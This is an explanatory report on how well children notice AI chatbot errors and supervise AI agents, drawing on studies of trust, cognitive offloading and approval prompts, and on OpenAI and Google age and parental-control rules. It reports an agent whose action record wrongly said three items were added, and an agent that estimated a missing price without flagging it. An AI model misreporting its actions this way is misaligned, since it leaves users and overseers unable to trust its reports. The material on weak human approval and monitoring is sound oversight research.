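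This could have shown how often children notice plausible mistakes, but the results don't include how many students did. Students did report feeling better informed. Their agreement with statements such as "I can identify when a chatbot provides a hallucinated (made-up) answer" rose by a little over half a point on a five-point scale, a large effect (d = 1.27 for middle school and 1.18 for high school). But there was no comparison group, and children who have just had lessons on AI errors may well feel better at spotting them whether or not they are.

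The planted errors may even have misled students into thinking that clear instructions will stop a chatbot from making errors. One middle-school student saw a chatbot make things up, added a rule telling it always to double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may have made the chatbot more careful, but it may also have raised the grade for the settings, which would have switched off the planted errors. Clear instructions can help with a real chatbot too, but they can't guarantee that the errors will stop.

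*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on 76 children aged 7 to 9, apparently the youngest group in the same project. Each child turned a familiar toy, such as a plush bear or a toy car, into a chatbot. The class read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* and asked the toys about it. Just before a lesson on AI mistakes, the teachers switched on planted errors, which could make a toy say five apples instead of three.

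The researchers found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy went against what a child expected. In 36, the toy forgot something or contradicted its own identity, for example by getting its name wrong. In 12, it misunderstood, ignored or refused the child. Only seven were about facts, and the other three were about what the toy could do. In all seven factual episodes, the child corrected the toy or restated the right answer, and in six the child also tested it again. One child accused a toy of lying and told it to tell the truth.

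Xiao and colleagues counted an episode only when the child's expectation was visible in the settings or the conversation, so their counts don't establish that children care more about a toy's name than about its accuracy. A child who believed that the caterpillar ate five apples might have given them nothing to count. Children also know a toy's name because they chose it, but they may have forgotten the number of apples. The paper doesn't say how many planted errors the children saw, so the seven episodes can't be turned into a detection rate.

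Of the 68 children whose messages the researchers analysed, 60 asked their toy at least one question that tested its knowledge, though the lessons encouraged this. At least 19 gave the toy a false statement to see how it would respond. One child said that the caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday, and the toy replied that it was Tuesday. The child then added a rule against making up story details and tried the same trick. This is a good test because the child knew the answer and could check it in the book.

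Asking a chatbot to reconsider is a weaker check. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* points out that when a chatbot changes its answer, students can't tell whether it has found the right one or is just agreeing with them. One of the high-school students who built chatbots liked a medium assertiveness setting because the chatbot would then accept corrections, but it might also accept wrong ones.

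### A game with an "accept" button

In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded how twelve children aged 8 to 10 in China responded when an AI gave them advice that was only partly right during a biology game. The children read a card about the topic and made their own judgement before the AI offered its suggestion. Each child could then accept the suggestion, question it or look for evidence.

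Of the 11 children with valid sessions, one accepted the suggestion, three looked for evidence, five questioned it and two never made a choice. This is only weak evidence that children tend to check. With one acceptance among nine choices, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 48%. Two of the three options were also forms of checking, so if all nine children had clicked at random, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance that no more than one of them accepted.

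The sample is even less able to show whether the AI's style matters. The researchers planned to give four children a friendly, partner-like AI, four a more tool-like one and four an AI that switched between the two, but the results describe four, five and two children, respectively. All four children with the friendly AI questioned it, perhaps because friendliness makes disagreement easier or because these children were confident about biology.

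The game is still useful because it records why children object. Of the five who questioned the AI, three identified the mistaken idea, one pointed to evidence in the game and one disagreed without a clear reason. Afterwards, the children strongly agreed that AI can make mistakes (4.83 out of 5), but they had just played a game in which the AI made one. Outside the game, chatbots rarely ask children whether they want to check an answer.

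### What a trust score measures

Asking children how much they trust AI is much easier than watching them use it, but it is only useful if their answers are meaningful. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) simplified an adult questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust technology and gave it to 289 children aged 9 to 11 at one primary school.

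Children's answers to the adapted questionnaire were not very consistent across questions. Researchers often measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others, and they usually want at least 0.7. The questionnaire's alpha was 0.60, or 0.64 without its weakest question. Unlike the others, that question was worded so that agreeing meant less trust, which may have confused some children.

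The researchers then developed a questionnaire for children to answer just after using an AI system. To test an early version, they had 85 children each ask ChatGPT at least two maths questions aloud. ChatGPT sometimes got them wrong, partly because of noise in the school's entrance hall. The final version has seven questions and was tested with 85 children, most of whom had also tested the early one. Its alpha was 0.76, but the answers did not closely fit a model in which all seven questions measure trust alone. The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, was 0.84, and researchers usually look for at least 0.90.

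Children's general trust in technology did not predict their trust after using the AI (correlation −0.14, plausible range −0.34 to 0.08). Ragone and colleagues conclude that the two questionnaires measure different things. Noise in the questionnaires could hide a real link, but not a strong positive one. Asking children whether they generally trust AI may therefore do little to predict how they will judge a system they have just used.

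Neither score measures calibrated trust. Two children could get the same trust score even if ChatGPT had got one child's sums right and the other's wrong. To find overtrust, researchers need to compare what a child believes with what is true. One question in the first survey came closer because it has a right answer. The question was whether what a voice assistant says is always true. About one child in six said yes, and half said "sometimes".

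### A clean record and less checking

The best evidence on what makes young children check comes from experiments without a chatbot. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) gave 60 children aged 4 to 6 an electronic book of statements about animals. Half the children saw 12 true statements, while the other half saw 12 that included four obviously false ones, such as the claim that zebras have red and green stripes. The children marked each statement right or wrong with the help of an accurate picture.

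The next chapter was about aliens called zorpies and included the claim that all zorpies have exactly three eyes. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses. A child could tap a zorpie to take off its glasses, and after each tap could accept the claim, reject it or check another zorpie. Every zorpie had three eyes, but a child could be certain of this only by checking all 20.

Children who had seen only true statements checked an average of 2.2 of the 20 zorpies, while those who had seen some false ones checked 6.6 (r = 0.43, a moderate effect). Much of that gap came from a few children who checked all or nearly all of them. A measure less affected by these children put the typical difference at about one zorpie. The effect remained when the researchers limited the influence of the highest scores.

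One or two extra checks will usually miss a rare exception. If two of the 20 zorpies had had the wrong number of eyes, a child who checked two zorpies would have had about a 19% chance of finding at least one exception, and a child who checked seven would have had a 59% chance. Orticio and colleagues ran a simulation with the children's actual numbers of checks and found that children who had seen false statements would have been more likely to catch a false claim.

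Their second experiment, with 62 children aged 4 to 7, varied the share of false statements from none to 80%. The statements looked like separate search results, and a different voice read each one. Children again checked more when they had heard more false statements, so they were apparently judging the whole collection and not just one speaker. Going from no false statements to 80% multiplied the odds of checking any given zorpie by roughly 2.4, with a plausible range from almost no effect to more than five times. Older children adjusted their checking more than younger ones did.

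The children became more careful but not dismissive. In the first experiment, 57 of the 60 eventually accepted the true claim about zorpies. This is much closer to calibrated trust than rejecting everything from a source that has made mistakes would be.

A chatbot that is usually right resembles the book with no errors, which led to the least checking. Checking a reliable source less often is sensible, but children can respond only to the errors they notice. To a child who notices one error in four, the chatbot looks more accurate than it is. She may also check its answers about medicine no more carefully than its answers about cartoons, even though a mistake about medicine would matter more, because its record looks the same to her on both.

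Orticio and colleagues suggest that exposing children to some obvious nonsense could prepare them for subtler falsehoods, and that shielding them from all obvious nonsense may do harm. Their experiments support the first step of this argument. But the children moved straight from the animals to the aliens, so nobody knows whether they would have been more careful the next day. The researchers note that adults who learn to resist misleading arguments can lose the benefit within 48 hours without reinforcement. One experiment found that blatant falsehoods made adults better at resisting subtle ones, but later attempts to repeat it failed.

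Checking was also unusually easy in the experiment. The children could find out the truth with a tap, and they knew the pictures were reliable. A child who doubts a chatbot's account of the French Revolution has to find another source, understand it and decide which to believe. She could be just as sceptical as the children in the experiment and still not check.

### Lessons, hedging and labels

Lessons about how AI works can change what children say about trusting it. Druga and Ko's young programmers grew more sceptical of smart devices as they trained their own models. Jessica Van Brummelen and her colleagues taught young people how conversational agents are programmed, where they get their information and how they process what people say. Ozturk and colleagues report that the participants described changes in their trust, including how competent and predictable they thought the agents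 were. In related work by Van Brummelen's team, children's trust shifted most when they learned about an agent's sources of information.

Knowing the sources is useful because it gives a child somewhere to check. But a change in the child's trust is an improvement only if the trust then matches the system's actual accuracy more closely.

In AI Puzzlers, the game with the unreliable explanations, children can see for themselves that the AI is wrong, as with the red and green zebra. They can also give the AI hints. Their first hints were vague, such as that a pattern was like a doughnut, and they had to learn to be more precise, for example by describing a white space surrounded by blue squares. More than 100 pupils in grades 3 to 8 tried the game, and 21 children aged 6 to 11 used it in further sessions. As AI improves, teachers will need to keep finding puzzles that a 7-year-old can solve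 but the AI can't.

None of these effects has been shown to last. Solyst and colleagues heard the girls' second thoughts during the same workshop, and Ozturk and colleagues surveyed students at the end of their course. Researchers could test whether children keep checking by giving them a chatbot with a few planted errors a month later and counting how many they catch.

A chatbot could also warn children that it may be wrong. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), learners adopted fewer incorrect answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. A warning on every answer can't help learners decide which ones to check. It may lead them to use the chatbot less overall and miss correct answers too. Warnings that appeared mainly on answers likely to be wrong would be more useful, but the chatbot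 would have to be able to identify those answers.

Besides the slider for how sure a chatbot sounded, the chatbot-building project's version for older students had a bar from 0 to 100 showing how confident the model was in each answer. A student could therefore see a firm statement next to a low score. The bar would help only if students looked at it and low scores did go with wrong answers.

A label can show that AI wrote something, but not whether it is true. It would help a teenager like Katarina, who didn't know whom she was writing to when a chatbot appeared in Snapchat. But the middle-school girls knew that every answer in their guessing game came from ChatGPT, and they still accepted most of the wrong ones. A child who thinks of AI as a very good calculator might even believe an answer because of the label.

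Scientific American advises parents to question a suspicious AI summary out loud and let their child watch them compare it with other sources. The workshop where some girls began multiplying by hand offers a little support for this advice. Nobody had told the others to check ChatGPT's arithmetic, but they picked up their pencils when they saw someone else checking it.

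## Can a child notice when a delegated task goes wrong?

Supervising an agent takes more than checking its answers. The 12-year-old whose agent signs her up for a climbing club has to do five things, roughly in this order:

1. Specify the task, including how far she can travel and what the agent may tell a stranger.
2. Foresee side effects, such as the club putting her mother's phone number on a public contact list.
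3. Follow the steps while the agent takes them.
4. Recognise an error, such as a date of birth with the day and month swapped.
5. Stop the agent, or undo what it has done.

Adults who supervise agents at work do much the same. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes software developers who plan a task for a coding agent, monitor it and review the result. When they find a mistake, they instruct the agent again or fix the code themselves, then review it again. They often fix it themselves because that's quicker. A child can correct the work herself only if she could have done the task, and she may have delegated it because she couldn't.

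Research on children covers some of the five steps more thoroughly than others. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid, such as a note or a device, to reduce mental work. These experiments show whether children recognise when they need help. Recognising this is part of metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and skill.

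### Saying what is wanted

Even a careful instruction leaves details unspecified. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

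The ticket task was less precise than it sounds, because prices changed from day to day and the agent had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family didn't. One noticed because the agent prompted them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In other tasks, several people changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the options. Even adults who know the technology may therefore still be specifying a task after the agent has started.

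Children can improve an instruction when they see it fail, as they did when giving an AI hints about visual puzzles. But when an agent guesses at a detail the child left out, she doesn't see a failure. For example, if she forgets to say that she can't travel after dark, the agent may still find a club, and she may not notice the omission until the first evening session.

Dicken, Suddendorf and colleagues tested a simpler kind of foresight than anticipating side effects. They gave children a limited number of tokens for marking hidden targets in a later search. Children aged 8 to 9 set aside proportionately more tokens for the difficult searches in advance. Those aged 6 to 7 did so only afterwards, when the researchers let them revise their choices.

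The younger children could recognise where help would have been useful only when it was too late to use it. With an agent, this would be like realising only after the organiser had replied that the email needed checking. But the older children had to predict only their own difficulty in a game they had already practised. A 9-year-old could do this well yet not foresee that a club might publish her mother's phone number, because foreseeing that would also require knowing what clubs do with their forms.

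### Knowing when help is needed

A child can know that a task is hard and still not act on that knowledge. Redshaw, Vandersee and colleagues (2018), in *Development of Children's Use of External Reminders for Hard‐to‐Remember Intentions*, tested 63 children aged 6.9 to 13.0 with a computer game about remembering instructions. In such games, as Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, the player drags numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but has to remember to take certain circles somewhere else, such as number 3 to the top. A player who doesn't trust her memory can move circle 3 next to the top edge at the start, as a reminder.

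The children had either one or three special circles to remember. They played first from memory and then with the option of setting reminders. Children aged 11 and over set many more reminders for three circles than for one, while children under 9 set them equally often in both cases.

The younger children did know that three circles were harder. When Redshaw and colleagues asked all the children to predict how well they would do, the younger children's predictions were, if anything, more sensitive to difficulty than the older children's. Gilbert and colleagues call this metacognitive knowledge without metacognitive control. By analogy, a 7-year-old might correctly say that the email is the part an agent is most likely to get wrong, but check it no more carefully than the colour of the club's logo.

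The age at which children gain this control depends on the task. In a simpler memory game, even 4-year-olds set more reminders for harder rounds once an experimenter had shown them how. When children had to invent the method themselves, most 10- and 11-year-olds did, but no 4- or 5-year-olds did. Showing children how to check an agent's work may therefore help well before they would think of it themselves.

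Relying on help all the time might also stop children from learning when they need it. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload Indiscriminately* (Armitage, Jones and Redshaw, 2025) tested this with 128 Australian children aged 6 to 9. Each child looked at upside-down sheets showing 16 stick figures and counted either the figures with blue faces or those with raised arms. The sheets lay on a turntable, and turning one the right way up made the arms easier to judge but didn't help with the colours.

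Half the children had to turn each of the first eight sheets, and the other half weren't allowed to turn any. All of them could then choose whether to turn each of the next eight. Overall, they turned about 68% of the sheets when counting arms and 18% when counting colours. The 8- and 9-year-olds were more selective than the younger children, and those who had been made to turn every sheet were the most selective. They seem to have learned when turning was pointless, rather than developing a habit of turning everything.

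This is mildly reassuring about children who start by delegating too much, but there are two reasons for caution. One is that turning the sheets in the first phase saved time when children counted arms, but didn't make their answers significantly more accurate. Armitage and colleagues suggest that the children may have wanted to avoid effort more than to improve their answers. The other is that turning a sheet for no reason takes effort, so a child soon learns to stop, while asking an agent to write an unnecessary email takes almost none.

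### Too little help, then too much

As they get older, children may go from using too few aids to using too many. In *Cognitive offloading bias in primary and secondary school students*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave students aged 7 to 15 a word-pair memory task. Compared with the best strategy, primary pupils relied too much on memory and secondary students too much on reminders. Lin and Al-Hada (2026), in *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, give the groups' ages as roughly 7 to 11 and 12 to 15.

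Using more reminders isn't a mistake in itself. Gilbert and colleagues describe a game in which players earn fewer points for each item they remember with a reminder. A player who remembers 55% of the items unaided would average 5.5 points per item if each one remembered unaided is worth 10 points. If the same player remembers every item with reminders, they should rely on memory when those items are worth 5 points each, but use reminders when they are worth 6. Someone with a worse memory should switch to reminders at a lower point value.

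Adults playing this kind of game usually choose reminders too often, as the secondary students did. Lack of confidence explains some of this bias, but a group of adults who were overconfident about their memory still used too many reminders. Paying people for good performance reduced the bias, which suggests they were partly avoiding mental effort. A teenager who lets an agent do all her planning may likewise know that she could do it herself.

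Lin and Al-Hada report that the bias was linked to how accurately children judged their own memory among the primary pupils, but not in the older group. Helping children judge their own abilities might therefore benefit a 9-year-old more than a 14-year-old. But this is only a correlation, and the reminders in such experiments are far more dependable than many of the tools a teenager might delegate tasks to.

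An AI agent resembles a human helper more than a written reminder, because it can do the job badly. *Can you help me?* (Armitage and Redshaw, 2024) describes a task in which the helper can fail. Participants had to remember 1, 5 or 10 locations on a screen and could hand the rest of a round to a helper at any point. One helper was right 83% of the time and the other was right 17% of the time, which participants could learn by watching both helpers play a different memory game. The 120 participants were adults aged 17 to 69, so the experiment can't show what children would do. A version for children would bring offloading research much closer to delegation, because a child would have to judge both her own memory and the helper's.

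### Following twenty steps

Even an agent that rarely gets a step wrong will often make a mistake somewhere in a long task. If it has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right, it has about a one in three chance of making at least one mistake.

Imperfect supervision can still be useful. A child who notices and corrects half the errors, without adding any of her own, raises the success rate of each step to 99% and of the whole task to about 82%. However, she has to look at the steps to do this, and nearly all of them will be correct.

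Adults find this hard too. In the study with the aquarium passes, participants could read a written record of the agent's actions and look at screenshots or a live view of the browser. Participants working with the agent still got the aquarium task wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price for a young person, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

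The record can also be wrong. In another task, a participant asked for extra food with a pizza order and believed a record saying the agent had added three items to the basket, which contained only two. A child who read every line of such a record would also have missed the mistake.

A shorter record is easier to read but may hide the error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next had 12 employees judge finished tasks using three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so some may have been harder. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, like the middle-school girl who trusted ChatGPT's instructions because they had numbered steps.

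Agents have improved since these experiments, so they would probably make fewer of these mistakes today. That helps the user, but it also means the user has to read more correct steps for every wrong one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that following an agent takes a lot of working memory, because the user has to keep track of its goal, its plan and what it has already done. A child would have to do this while learning what a normal sign-up looks like.

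### What ten good results are worth

A child may reasonably start to trust an agent after it has completed several tasks without an obvious mistake, but how much she should trust it depends on how likely she was to notice a mistake.

If a child thinks her agent is equally likely to be 95% or 80% reliable, and it then completes ten tasks correctly, she should be about 85% sure that she has the more reliable one. A 95%-reliable agent would complete all ten correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and an 80%-reliable agent about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so ten successes are about 5.6 times as likely with the better agent.

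If she misses half of all errors, the 95%-reliable agent will seem right to her 97.5% of the time, and the 80%-reliable agent 90% of the time. Ten apparent successes in a row would happen about 78% of the time with the better agent and 35% with the worse one. Such a run favours the better agent by only about 2.2 to 1, so she should be about 69% sure that she has the better one. She would need roughly 22 apparent successes to learn as much as she would from ten she could check properly.

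An error she does notice is still strong evidence that the agent is the less reliable one. It favours that conclusion by 4 to 1 however many other errors she misses, as long as she is equally likely to miss either agent's errors. A child who can't judge most of an agent's work should therefore be slow to trust a clean record, but take an obvious mistake seriously.

Assuming that half of all errors are missed isn't especially pessimistic. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 more employees, all with some experience of agents, about five minutes to judge each finished task. The participants could use the web freely, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. The published percentages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with both the original display and an improved one. The improved display raised their average confidence in the wrongly accepted answers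 from 3.6 to 4.8 on a 7-point scale.

Selective trust experiments avoid this problem by using objects the child can already name, such as a brush, so she can notice every error the informant makes. The experiments can show whether a child uses an informant's past accuracy to decide whom to trust, but not whether she could accurately track the errors of an agent whose work she can't judge.

Adults can also fail to distinguish good sources from bad ones when they don't know the answers. Armitage and Redshaw describe an experiment by Jaeger and colleagues in which adults tried to recognise words they had studied, with hints from two sources. One source was right 75% of the time and the other 50%, but participants followed both about equally. They favoured the better source when the other was right only 25% of the time. In later research, adults distinguished between sources better after practising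 with feedback on whether their own answers were right.

### Losing the knowledge needed to check

Handing over a task can also leave a child with less knowledge to check the result. In *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing in children*, Goldberg and Magen had 40 children aged 10 and 11 and 40 adults write down lists of 20 words. The paper concludes that children who save information elsewhere do less to store it in memory. This is often worthwhile, since few people need to memorise a shopping list, but a child who never learned what was on the list can't tell if the agent left out the milk.

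Lin and Al-Hada describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with a general-purpose chatbot did better during practice but worse on a later test without it. A version designed to protect learning reduced the harm. The test measured mathematics, not the ability to supervise an AI agent, but a student who can't solve a problem will probably also find it harder to spot a mistake in an agent's solution.

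The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and warn that people who use agents to learn something new may never develop the skills to supervise them. Unlike an adult whose skills have faded, a child who has never written to a stranger has not yet learned how, so she may not notice that the agent's email is rude.

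This is also hard to notice as it happens. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 589 university students and early-career workers. Letting AI do the thinking and using it to support one's own thinking were linked to similar immediate benefits, but only letting AI do the thinking was linked to people reporting less independent judgement later. The survey can't show what caused the difference, and the participants were adults. A child would probably find it at least as hard to tell the two uses apart while doing homework.

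Adults also miss many errors when they supervise agents, so the difference between them and children is one of degree. Children probably do worse on most tasks because they know less about what can go wrong and, when young, are less likely to put extra effort where they know it is needed. The gap will vary by task. For example, a 12-year-old who climbs every week might easily notice that an agent has chosen a club without a climbing wall, while her father might not.

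### Stopping, undoing and fetching an adult

Children respond when a machine's failure is obvious. In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested 59 children aged 8 to 10 at schools in Portugal. A small robot called Simon told each child to ask it to call the researcher back into the room. When the child asked, Simon replied, "Sorry I do not understand." It failed three times before doing as the child asked. A researcher secretly controlled the robot.

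Many children repeated the request, simplified it or added detail. Some spoke more slowly or firmly, and others began to say "please". As the failures continued, more children ignored the robot, stood up or looked for the researcher. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment also rephrased their requests and became frustrated, but they didn't look for the researcher in the same way.

Parreira and colleagues reasonably regard going to find the researcher as competent problem-solving, because the child wanted the researcher to return and the robot was only a means to that end. An 8-year-old who leaves a failing robot to fetch an adult has arguably supervised it better than one who asks it a fourth time.

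But the children didn't have to detect the failure, because Simon announced it. An agent that emails the wrong club will probably report that it has sent the email. The children also had no harmful action to interrupt and nothing to undo. Their ratings of the robot's competence and trustworthiness did not change reliably after the failures, so recognising one failure may not make a child more careful with the next task. However, Simon did eventually do what they asked, and the exchange lasted only about 36 seconds on average.

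The children also seemed to overlook a less obvious fault. Simon interrupted some of them while they were answering a question, and 21 of 25 moved on to its next question without acknowledging the interruption. They may have noticed but been too polite to object, or they may not have minded. In either case, a child who goes along with a machine's interruptions may find it hard to stop an agent halfway through a task.

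After an error, the user has to find where it began. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. Participants usually checked the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything that followed. An agent that books the wrong travel date, for example, may also book the hotel and taxi for the wrong date.

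Checking partway through limits this damage. In a larger test with 48 participants, 81% preferred a few well-timed checks to a single check at the end, and the well-timed checks reduced average task completion time by about 14%. Checking every step would also catch errors early, but one participant in the smaller study said they would rather do the task themselves than check that often.

Redoing a step can fix a mistake in a spreadsheet or an unpaid shopping basket. It can't undo the sharing of an address that a stranger has already read, although a child can ask the organiser to delete the email. Developers often build in a request for approval before steps that can't be fully undone.

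### Does it help to ask for approval?

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses its next action. This protects a child only if she is more likely to refuse a bad action than a good one. If she would press "Allow" for both the right email and the wrong one, the prompt adds a step but doesn't prevent the mistake.

Adults often approve requests too readily. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and can ask permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would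 approve 99% of them.

A test with known dangers is more informative. According to Hyrax, a software blog that discusses Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial reason to emphasise this comparison, because it was explaining why it had made automated checking the default. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a safeguard that depends on people paying attention.

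Users rejected an agent's overall plan much more often than its individual requests, 39% of the time according to Hyrax. The blog infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. This may be right, but people can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

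Even a child who pays full attention may not understand the request. Showing a 10-year-old only a few prompts could prevent fatigue, but it wouldn't teach her what it means to share her contacts or accept a club's liability waiver. Reading the waiver slowly wouldn't help much either. If she approves the waiver, the company or her parents might take that as evidence that someone has checked it.

Prompts are more likely to work when they ask about things the child knows. She can confirm her birthday, say whether she is free on Tuesdays and notice that an email mentions her asthma. "Your message tells the organiser where you live. Send it?" gives her a much better chance of noticing a problem than "Allow this action?" because it states the consequence. This may be particularly useful for younger children, who can recognise that something is risky and still not check it more carefully.

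Even when a prompt is clear, a child may lack the knowledge to answer it. She can see that the email includes her address but not know whether clubs normally need it. For decisions like that, the agent could wait until she has asked an adult. Many of the Portuguese children tried to ask one when Simon wouldn't listen.

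## What do companies let AI agents do for minors?

OpenAI's and Google's rules don't allow a 12-year-old to use an AI agent to join a climbing club. Once she turns 13, OpenAI gives her an agent that can browse the web unless a parent turns this off, while Google makes her wait until she is 18.

| Service in 2026 | Under 13 | 13 to 17 | 18 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (chat) | No | Yes, with teen protections | Yes |
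| ChatGPT Work (agent) | No | Yes, with web browsing on by default | Yes |
| Gemini (chat) | If a parent turns it on | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks in Gemini (agent) | No | No | Yes, in some countries |

A minimum age of 13 for chat is common. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) checked the policies of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five barred children under 13, although Google made an exception for children whose parents consent and supervise the account.

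### The switches on ChatGPT Work

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, stricter limits on sensitive content and more controls for parents. OpenAI automatically applies this version to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18.

ChatGPT Work is the part of ChatGPT that acts as an agent. It can run code, use plugins and other apps, and visit websites in a "cloud browser". OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in November 2026, lists the settings that parents can change after linking their account to a teenager's. These include "Codex network access", which controls whether the code ChatGPT Work runs can connect to online services, and "Cloud browser", which controls whether ChatGPT Work can visit public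 websites. Both settings are on by default.

When a parent turns off the first switch, "network access", the agent can still search, use plugins and apps, and open websites in the cloud browser. The parent might mistakenly think it is offline.

Each switch also allows or blocks a whole tool. If the girl were 14, her mother could block ChatGPT Work from visiting the club's website or allow it, but she couldn't control what it entered there. OpenAI lists no setting that makes the agent wait for a parent before it submits a form, and no separate switch for purchases or messages. However, when a parent asks ChatGPT to change one of their child's settings, it shows them the change and waits for them to choose "Allow" or "Deny".

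Linking accounts doesn't let parents see a teenager's conversations, history or activity, so they can't see what the agent does. This protects a 15-year-old who wants to ask about something private, but it also means her mother wouldn't see an email the agent had sent to a stranger.

The controls depend on the teenager's cooperation. She has to agree to link her account to her parent's. She can't change the parent's settings while the accounts are linked, but she can unlink them at any time. If she does, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* calls an account that isn't linked to a parent the simplest loophole.

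Many families may never link accounts. Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media, argue that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Their article, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, lists the number of linked accounts among the things they want OpenAI to disclose. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether these controls protect many teenagers or few.

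### When a parent gets an alert

OpenAI notifies linked parents about some dangers. Trained reviewers can send an alert about self-harm or signs of disordered eating, and OpenAI may also tell parents if it closes or suspends an account over violence. But several of these alerts don't cover the agent. Alerts about disordered eating apply only to ordinary chats, as do those sent when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over violence. Parents can use "Quiet hours" to block both chat and ChatGPT Work at times they choose.

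An agent could also harm a teenager in ways that none of these alerts cover. For example, it could give her address to a fraudulent website without any sign of violence, self-harm or an eating disorder. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts across seven kinds of risk. The researchers used software to write and refine risky prompts. Trained people then entered the prompts in a child's ChatGPT account and watched the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

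Prompts about physical harm produced the most alerts. Prompts about pornography and some health questions sometimes produced them, and prompts about fraud, malware, hate speech and privacy violations produced none. The experiment tested conversations and took place before ChatGPT for Teens existed, so it can't show how often the current alerts work. But OpenAI's November list of reasons for notifying a parent still doesn't include fraud or privacy.

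### Google's agents are for adults

Google has relaxed several conditions on who can use its agents but kept the age limit. In March 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* required users to be at least 18, be in the United States and have a Google AI Ultra subscription. It also excluded work accounts, school accounts and supervised accounts, which parents manage. Google still listed the age and country requirements in May.

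That month, Google announced another agent, Gemini Spark, which can keep working after the user closes their laptop. INSIDEA's *Gemini Spark (Now Called Task)* (2026), a guide by a marketing company that checked Google's rules on 20 October, reports that Google had since renamed Spark and made it available on a cheaper subscription and in many more countries. Users still had to be at least 18. By November, Google was offering the agent free in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan, but still only to adults, according to its *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

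Google's warnings to those adults suggest why it might keep teenagers out. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that the agent should ask for confirmation before it sends a message, buys something or submits a form. It may also hand control to the user to enter a password or payment details. But Google describes the user's "active supervision" as the most important protection, as it did for Gemini Agent.

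Checking an agent's actions before approving them is a lot to ask of a 13-year-old, or even an adult. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, human testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Gemini Agent had a "Confirm all" button, which let a user approve a list of tasks without considering each one.

Stopping the agent can be confusing too. If Spark is browsing in Chrome, pressing "Stop" in the browser's side panel ends the browsing, but Spark may continue the task in a browser on a remote computer or with a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different "Stop" in Spark's own text box. A scheduled task can also run when the user is offline and unable to stop it.

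The Chrome feature, called auto browse, may ask the user to take over when a task involves making a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. In the climbing example, it might stop when it had to accept the club's terms or create an account for the girl. It would also aim to ask before sending the email.

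These safeguards let a person decide, but Google also holds that person responsible for the result, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Whether a minor could be held responsible in the same way is a legal question.

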